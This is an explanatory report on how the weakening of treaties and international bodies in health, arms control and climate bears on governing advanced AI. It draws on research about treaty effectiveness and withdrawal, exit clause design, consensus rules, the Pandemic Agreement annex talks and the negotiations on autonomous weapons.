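# What the erosion of multilateral cooperation means for the international governance of advanced AI

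## What international AI governance consists of and what is eroding around it

International AI governance consists of the agreements, forums and technical bodies through which states try to manage AI's cross-border effects. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. It has no worldwide treaty and no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments are building it while older agreements on health, arms control and climate are losing members, expiring or stalling. Multilateral erosion is the weakening of agreements and bodies open to all or most states, whether by withdrawal, blocked decisions, lost funding or non-compliance.

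### Basic terms

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, and a universal treaty is one that every state may join. States usually join in two steps, signing and then ratifying. A government that signs a treaty shows that it accepts the text and intends to join. It should then do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the specific duties. The state takes on those duties when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Most treaties bind nobody until a minimum number of states have ratified them.

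There can be a wide gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. By October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Governments that have signed it therefore owe nothing specific under it for now.

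Soft law consists of declarations, codes and pledges that are not legally binding. A government can drop these commitments without giving notice, although ignoring them may damage its reputation.

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States do some of this from a distance with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. The rest requires on-site inspection, in which people enter the other side's facilities. Verification is separate from enforcement. Even if inspectors prove that a state has cheated, the other parties must still decide whether to respond. Many agreements provide for neither verification nor enforcement and rely on self-reporting, which is much weaker because a party that cheats can also falsify its report.

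Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. People who design agreements are interested in compute because chips and data centres are physical objects that an outsider can hope to find and count, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone holding it can copy. An agreement could, for example, set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run falls under its rules. Compute is also concentrated in a few countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to United Nations panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

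A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, and governments have no common test for deciding. Under an executive order of June 2026, the United States decides which models count as "covered frontier models" in a classified process, so other states cannot see what threshold it uses. Several governments have set up AI testing institutes, public bodies that evaluate such models for dangerous abilities. Some of these were originally called "AI safety institutes".

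### The arrangements that exist in December 2026

The table covers the main arrangements that aim at shared rules, shared evidence or warnings about AI.

| Arrangement | Members | Binding? | Does anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU had ratified by October 2026 | Yes, once in force; it was not in force by October 2026 | No inspectors; parties will report on themselves |
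| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (first report July 2026) | 40 experts from all five UN regions | No; it assesses evidence | No commitments to check |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first session July 2026) | All 193 UN member states | No; it is a forum for discussion | No commitments to check |
| Declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Different at each summit; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park | No; soft law | No |
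| International network of AI testing institutes (first meeting November 2024) | Nine states and the EU at its founding | No; technical cooperation | No; members work on how to test models, and do not police one another |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (agreed September 2026) | The United States and China | No treaty; a political commitment by both governments | No |

Only one row contains legal duties, and no body in any row is responsible for checking whether governments keep their promises. The Council of Europe (2024) convention comes closest, because its text requires each party to report on its own measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, reaches a similar view of AI governance more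 broadly, including domestic law. It argues that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to limit what frontier models can do, how companies deploy them across borders or how armed forces use them.

Some of the arrangements are also provisional. The UN General Assembly has given the scientific panel a three-year remit, but it has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The US–China channel is newer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced it on 26 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the two governments' public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

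The table omits two larger projects because their main purpose is something other than restraint. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, which it presents as a way for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation; 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after a summit in June. Both projects show that governments are still willing to join new international groupings on AI, but they are weaker evidence that governments will accept limits on what they build.

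### Losses in three older fields

Over the same period, agreements and bodies in health, arms control and climate suffered the following setbacks.

**Health**

- *20 May 2025.* The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as a legally binding instrument and the first of its kind. States left one part for later, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and negotiators have not finished it.
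- *22 January 2026.* The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect, a year after it gave notice.

**Arms control**

- *5 February 2026.* New START expired. It was the last treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, at 1,550 deployed warheads each.

**Climate, and international bodies generally**

- *7 January 2026.* President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that directed US agencies to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the climate regime, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. (A regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits by which states handle one subject.) An order of this kind starts a departure and does not complete it. The climate convention, for one, requires a year's notice.
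- *27 January 2026.* The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord on limiting global warming, for the second time. It had first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021.

This list doesn't show a general loss of faith in treaties. Three of the five entries are decisions by one government, the United States, within about a year, and nearly every other member stayed in WHO and the Paris Agreement when it left. New START expired on the date set in its text, and the two parties did not replace it. The Pandemic Agreement has never been in force, so it is not a case of a working treaty breaking down. The list also omits every treaty that kept working through 2025 and 2026, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

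Still, these cases are important. The United States, the state that left, has three quarters of the large-scale AI computing power in the UN panel's figures, and the two parties to New START hold most of the world's nuclear weapons. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of what it was meant to govern.

### The question, and three outcomes to predict

A setback in health or arms control is evidence about AI governance only to the extent that its cause would also affect AI agreements. Some causes belong to the subject matter. A dispute over the physical properties of viruses or missiles may have no equivalent for software, or it may have a close one that nobody has looked for. Other causes belong to the forum. Under a consensus rule, for example, any participant can stop a decision by objecting, and AI negotiations would face the same problem in any body with that rule.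 Setbacks may also stem from relations between particular rivals or from the outlook of whoever is in office.

The last of these carries over most directly, and is perhaps the least permanent. At the November 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That is a serious obstacle to a universal AI treaty today. An election could remove it, but would not resolve any technical difficulty in telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

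Asking whether an AI agreement will "work" runs together three outcomes that need separate predictions:

1. States reach an agreement.
2. The parties keep it.
3. It reduces the danger.

The same Shenzhen meeting shows how far apart reaching an agreement, complying with it and reducing the danger can be. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Whether they did is a little uncertain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has Xi urging both countries to keep AI under human control, which is close, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. If they did agree, it is very hard for an outsider to observe whether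 their armed forces comply, because a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds leaves much the same trace as one who weighs it for an hour. Even if both sides comply faithfully, the effect on the danger depends on how carefully humans typically review the recommendations.

Countries can also comply fully with a formal treaty without reducing the risks that frontier models pose before release or in war. The Council of Europe convention's stated aim is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence entirely, along with most research and development on systems not yet available for use, except testing that could interfere with any of these. If every signatory ratified and fully obeyed the convention, a company could still train a dangerous frontier model, and an army could still deploy one, without any breach.

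An agreement can have respectable odds at each stage but poor odds overall. A proposed agreement might have a 50% chance of being made, a 70% chance that its parties then keep it, and a 40% chance that, if they do, it makes a real difference to the danger. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14%. These numbers are illustrative, and the result is slightly too low because an agreement that some parties break can still do some good.

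The three chances also depend on one another, because the terms negotiators choose affect all of them. Asking less of states makes them more likely to sign and comply, but usually makes the agreement less likely to change anything. A deep cut in what states may build, for example, would matter more if it held, but would give each state more reason to refuse it or cheat. A high rate of compliance across a set of treaties may therefore mean that treaties change what states do, or that states mostly sign treaties that require what they were going to do anyway.

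## How often treaties work, and how states leave them

Since compliance rates alone are ambiguous, researchers have tried to measure directly what treaties change. The broadest attempt is a synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They looked for every study that quantified the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. A co-author told the magazine Nautilus that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 such studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

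The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration. To put the results on one scale, the team converted each into a Z-statistic, the size of the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty around it. A high Z can therefore come from either a large effect or a very precise estimate of a small one.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. A few may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, but linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, to lower rates.

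Outside trade and finance, the team found that enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not. If the same holds for AI, the Council of Europe convention is less likely to work, because its parties will only report on themselves. Effects also seemed smaller when more countries took part in the negotiations. They were larger when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may influence governments before the law does. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign when they are already changing their policies.

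The title of their summary somewhat overstates the evidence. As Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, the treaties without a measurable effect include some that nobody has studied rigorously. Security treaties are particularly hard to study. For example, nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so researchers have few similar non-members to compare with its members. The enforcement result is also only a correlation, and states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep.

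### Why high compliance can mean shallow promises

By the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, whom their critics called the managerial school, had concluded that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment does little to make them do so. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic change, and recommended helping violators comply.

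Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut make no more mistakes than others, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. To interpret a compliance rate, one has to know the treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

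They then use a simple model to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either would gain in the short run by cheating, and the other can respond only by going back to high tariffs for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

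Early nuclear arms control fits this picture quite well. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was not building any more. The second, in 1979, would have let each side's total number of weapons grow by 50–70%. The 1991 START treaty is a harder case, because it cut warheads by about 40% with no formal means of punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep treaties exist, but suggest that START was shallower than it looks, because its depth is judged against earlier Soviet plans and the Soviet Union was collapsing. They may be right, but if political change can always explain away a deep treaty, their theory becomes difficult to test.

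Statistical work on selection has concentrated on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article undertake, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, states that had accepted it restricted payments in about 26% of the years observed, and the others in about 76%. Taken alone, this gap of 50 percentage points suggests that the article is very effective.

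von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that much of the change came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years beforehand. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so the signatories were a group that had already done most of what the article required. After a statistical correction for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little constraining power of its own.

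*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005), a reply published alongside that article, raised two kinds of objection. The first was theoretical. A treaty can both screen out governments that do not intend to comply and restrain those that join, because a government that has staked its reputation will try harder to keep its word when conditions worsen. The treaty may even cause some of the reform that precedes signing, since governments may change their policies to be able to join.

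Simmons and Hopkins also objected on statistical grounds. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's method reduced this to about 13. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the difference to other modelling choices, including how each model handled the passage of time. They then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, and estimated an effect of 24 points in the year after signing. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Pairing also cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries, which was von Stein's original complaint.

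Signing probably had some effect, but a simple comparison of members with non-members probably exaggerates it greatly. It's less clear that the effect would carry over to AI. Simmons explained it by arguing that a government that broke its promise would lose credibility with financial markets, which watch payment restrictions closely. If a government secretly exceeded a limit on AI training, there might be no comparable group watching.

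### Ways out of a treaty

A state that no longer wants to keep a treaty has several alternatives to breaking it.

| Route | What the state does | Warning to the others | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | Announces that it will leave and remains a party until a waiting period ends | Usually six months to a year | US withdrawal from WHO, January 2025 to January 2026 |
| Supreme-interest clause | Declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and then gives notice | Six months in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; three in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, December 2001 to June 2002 |
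| Lapse | Lets a fixed term run out | Years, since the date is in the text | New START, February 2026 |
| Withheld money | Remains a member and stops paying | None | US funding of WHO during 2025 |

Many arms control treaties have a supreme-interest clause, which lets a state leave if it decides that events have endangered its supreme interests. Because the state judges this for itself, in practice it only has to give reasons and wait before leaving.

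Some treaties have no exit clause. For these, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, presumes that a state may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Helfer (2005) found that states under enough pressure leave anyway. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left WHO early in the Cold War, although its constitution had no withdrawal clause. They returned within a few years and accepted the organisation's description of their absence as a pause in participation.

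When Congress approved US membership of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the current financial year. President Trump first gave notice in July 2020. Joe Biden won the November election and cancelled the notice on his first day in office, with almost half of the year left. Trump gave notice again after returning to office in January 2025, and this time the year ended while he was still president. The one-year wait allowed an election to reverse the first withdrawal, but only because Trump had given notice late in his term.

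The United States stopped funding WHO well before its membership ended. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to pause funding, and the country left a year later with its dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid, despite the condition that Congress had set. WHO, whose largest donor had been the United States, was cutting its budget and staff months before the withdrawal took legal effect. Any AI body that depended on one government for most of its money or computing power would be exposed in the same way, whatever its exit clause.

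### How often states leave, and who follows

States rarely withdraw formally from treaties or international organisations. The United Nations Treaty Series records 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and 572 unilateral exits, fewer than one for every hundred ratifications. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from 534 international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, with no upward trend. It estimates that states carry out about 10% of their threats to leave, and that about half of the states that leave eventually return.

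These counts should give members of an AI treaty only limited reassurance. They treat every exit alike, so a minor contributor leaving a commodity group counts as much as the United States leaving WHO. The second count also stops in 2022, before the latest withdrawals. The US list of 66 bodies, however, is less of a break with the past than its length suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that it includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs.

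In their data, a state is more likely to withdraw when its preferred policies are far from those of other members, or when its power is declining relative to theirs. A state that expects its influence to shrink has a reason to use it now. They see most exits as an extreme form of bargaining. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, secured lower costs for itself, and dropped the plan before the waiting period ended. An AI treaty would be very vulnerable to this tactic, because the country with three quarters of the large-scale computing power could reopen the terms by giving notice of withdrawal.

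Nationalist and populist governments are not systematically more likely to withdraw, and organisations with strong enforcement do not lose members at a higher rate. The enforcement finding is encouraging for anyone who wants penalties in an AI treaty, but selection affects it too, because states that dislike strong enforcement may never have joined.

Since 1945, one country's withdrawal seems to have made others more likely. But over the longer period from 1914, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals rarely spread between countries, and that clusters more often reflect geopolitical turmoil or one country leaving several bodies at once. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but nearly all the other members stayed, which looks more like the pattern they describe.

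An organisation usually survives the loss of a member. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on any general link between withdrawal and collapse, but in a 2026 brief the same researchers make an exception for founding members, whose exit does raise the risk. Withdrawal may also harm the state that leaves, even if the organisation survives. Schmidt examined treaties registered with the UN and found that fellow members later ratify fewer agreements with a state that has withdrawn. If that pattern holds, the US withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 could make it harder for Washington to find partners for an AI agreement, even under a president who wanted one.

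### What this means for the terms of an AI treaty

Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The United States can also join an international agreement through an executive agreement, which the president concludes either on the office's existing authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Relying on presidential authority alone is much quicker, but it limits what the agreement can require. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how negotiators left the Paris Agreement with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States later left it.

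Senate consent does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. Helfer notes that US lawyers usually think a president may withdraw without the approval of Congress, although some dispute this. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Trump has ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, both of which the Senate had approved. A Senate vote may be useful mainly as reasonable evidence that a commitment will outlast one president, because sixty-seven votes normally require support from both parties. A study of Article VIII that Warren co-wrote found that a shift in the executive's partisan orientation, in either direction, affects whether a country keeps its commitments.

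Congress could also make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. It could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, although this would not stop a president from neglecting the treaty.

The strictest exit clause may not be the best one. Helfer argues that an exit right works like insurance, because a state that knows it can leave if the bargain turns out badly may accept deeper obligations at the start. This matters a great deal for AI, since no government can be confident how much a given limit will harm its interests in five years. The same right also makes it easier for a state to threaten to leave whenever it wants better terms. A strict clause would discourage such threats and deter less serious states from joining, but it might also deter the most important ones.

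The length of the notice period should depend on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach what the agreement forbids after it stops complying. Suppose a treaty prohibited training runs above a certain size. A state that complied until the notice expired would give the others a warning equal to the notice period plus the breakout time. If it already had the chips and data centres, breakout might take only months, so most of the warning would have to come from the notice period. The three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks too short for that. But a longer period helps only if the other parties can verify whether the departing state is still complying.

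Rules for a fast-moving technology can also go out of date. A training threshold written permanently into a treaty may soon cover the wrong models, as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation or sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless the parties renew them. The end of New START shows the danger of sunset clauses. If relations are bad on the renewal date, the parties can lose the whole agreement even though no one has withdrawn. A safer design would keep the treaty in force indefinitely and put the threshold in an annex that the parties review every year or two, with the old threshold applying until they agree on a new one. Helfer describes treaties that permit exit only at fixed intervals. An AI treaty could permit exit just after each review, so that states would know the updated rules before deciding whether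 to stay.

### Why past failures are weak evidence about an AI treaty

The 2022 synthesis measured whether treaties had their intended effects, the Article VIII studies measured compliance, and the withdrawal counts measured membership. These results cannot be combined into a single failure rate, which is one difficulty with using them to argue that treaties tend to fail and that an AI treaty would therefore probably fail too.

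There are also few relevant cases. Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, of which the synthesis covered 53, and only a small number of treaties have ever tried to make rival powers limit a strategically valuable technology. A forecast of how well an AI treaty would work depends largely on which past treaties are used for comparison. An agreement on how to test commercial models might resemble a trade treaty, and trade treaties have a good record. An agreement to cap the largest training runs looks more like arms control, where the synthesis found no measurable effect.

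AI is most often compared to nuclear weapons, but the comparison is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, is harder to detect, and is developed in large part by private companies. Hatz answers that comparisons can be useful even where the two differ, because working out why a nuclear policy would not transfer teaches us something about AI. That is a good reason to study how particular treaties worked or broke down, but it does not justify applying the failure rate of nuclear treaties to AI.

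Finally, failures that share a cause are weaker evidence than their number suggests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that treaties are in general decline. If they are, a given treaty has a 60% chance of a serious setback over some period; if they are not, the chance is 30%. The observer then sees three setbacks.

- If the three are independent, they are 0.6³ ÷ 0.3³ = 8 times as likely in a decline. The probability of a decline rises from 50% to 8/9, or 89%.
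- If all three follow from a single election result, which is itself twice as likely in a decline, they count as one piece of evidence. The probability rises to 2/3, or 67%.

The US departures from WHO, the Paris Agreement and the 66 bodies are much closer to the second case. They justify pessimism mainly about an AI treaty that depends on the current US government.

A more direct argument for pessimism does not rely on the older treaties. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Both obstacles would remain even if the United States rejoined WHO.

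## How consensus rules and disputes over benefits stall universal treaties

US policy explains little of the trouble with the Pandemic Agreement. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025, and the remaining states adopted the text that May. Since then, the main dispute has been between developing countries and the European Union, and it would probably continue under any US administration. The agreement is therefore better evidence of how universal treaties work than another US withdrawal would be.

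### How an objection turns into a price

Under a consensus rule, a text is adopted only if no state objects. When many states take part, this is unlikely even if most are willing to accept the text. If each of 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting it, the chance that none objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments do not decide independently, and they can often persuade an objector to accept. But a government that knows the others need its consent can ask for something in return, even if it already favours the text.

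The other states may offer the objecting state money or a concession elsewhere in the text. Often they soften the disputed wording instead, so no state has to give anything up, but the treaty becomes less effective. If one side cares too much about an issue to drop it and the other would lose too much by conceding it, they postpone it to an annex or a later protocol. A firm refusal by one important state can also end the talks, as happened in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

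A majority vote can adopt a treaty's text but can't make the states whose participation matters most join. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it.

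The UN climate talks run on consensus because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. In practice, whether an objection blocks a decision depends largely on who objects and who is in the chair. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of governments, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, prevented the conference from adopting a deal that the largest emitters had supported. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared new texts adopted over Bolivia's objection. A chair would probably not overrule China or Saudi Arabia in the same way. At Belém in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not include it.

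### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. One of its committees had approved the text the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Negotiators secured its adoption by postponing the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with their genetic sequences, which let a laboratory start designing a vaccine without a physical sample. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO as they produced them during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. The annex has to specify who shares what, when, and under what contract.

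Delaying signature until the annex is finished protects developing countries, because richer states could otherwise bring the duties they care about most into force, such as disease surveillance, and leave vaccine sharing unfinished. But the delay also means that a dispute over one article holds up all the others.

Negotiators missed their deadline to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Their seventh round ended in July without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026), and two more rounds followed in September and November.

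Developing countries mainly want certainty about what they will get. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the September round asked for standard contracts with manufacturers. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean states, rejected voluntary contributions or goodwill as a substitute. The Africa Group also wants samples and data to stay with countries or regional centres, which would release them only to manufacturers that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

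Accounts of the EU's position differ. Cullinan reports that the EU opposes such contracts, and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". But *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes an EU proposal that includes legally binding contracts. The disagreement is probably about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or set minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

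The two sides also disagree about what countries must share and how quickly. Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote a detailed account of the September talks, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

- **Speed.** Many richer countries want a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The EU worries that a state might otherwise keep quiet because it sees no active risk. Many other states want to assess the risk first, since a new virus in a remote animal population may threaten nobody yet.
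- **Scope.** Some richer countries want access to pathogens that cause serious outbreaks short of a pandemic, but would not commit to sharing vaccines in those outbreaks. One developing-country delegate answered that, without benefits at that stage, there could be no duty to share at that stage.
- **Definition.** Most richer states want the pathogens covered to be a category "including" those on a list. Many developing states prefer "comprised of", which would close the category and make their obligations definite.

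These points are hard to settle, though none looks impossible on its own, because each side's duties depend on what it gets from the other. Neither wants to concede a point until it has seen the whole bargain. States have not even agreed that sharing will be a legal obligation.

It is also debatable how much bargaining power the samples provide. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that manufacturers can often get the same pathogen or its sequence from another source, and that proving which sample led to which product may be impractical. Love would impose the duty to share when a government authorises or buys a vaccine, because that is when governments have real power over manufacturers. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan made the opposite case in November, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is different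 from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Pakistan is probably right about the first days of an outbreak, when perhaps only one country has the virus, but Love's argument gets stronger as more laboratories obtain copies.

The new target for adopting the annex is May 2027, with further rounds planned for January, February and March. After the November round, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But co-chairs have good reason to sound hopeful, and nine rounds have not produced an agreed annex. The other co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. Even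 if the Assembly adopts the annex on time, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, which could take years.

### The UN's two AI bodies

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI have not stalled, largely because neither negotiates. The General Assembly created both without a vote in August 2025. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal space for exchanging practices and reviewing evidence. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

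The consensus behind the two bodies had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A majority vote was enough because the panel can work without American consent, but a limit on training runs would need it.

The United States still attended the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July, at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that its representative, a White House science adviser, talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. The session produced no commitments, and its mandate did not require any. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a later expert discussion, where several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

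The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel's reports easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves a forum with no power to make decisions to work out how to respond to them.

### Autonomous weapons: a mandate loses its verb

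States have gone furthest towards negotiating limits on AI in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties had to choose whether to start negotiating binding rules.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it should. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

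Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

| When | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
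| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold is a critic who works for the advocacy group Lex International, but other reports agree on the result. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Russia reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The majority repeatedly made concessions to keep Russia and the United States involved, but either can still block a treaty under the resulting mandate.

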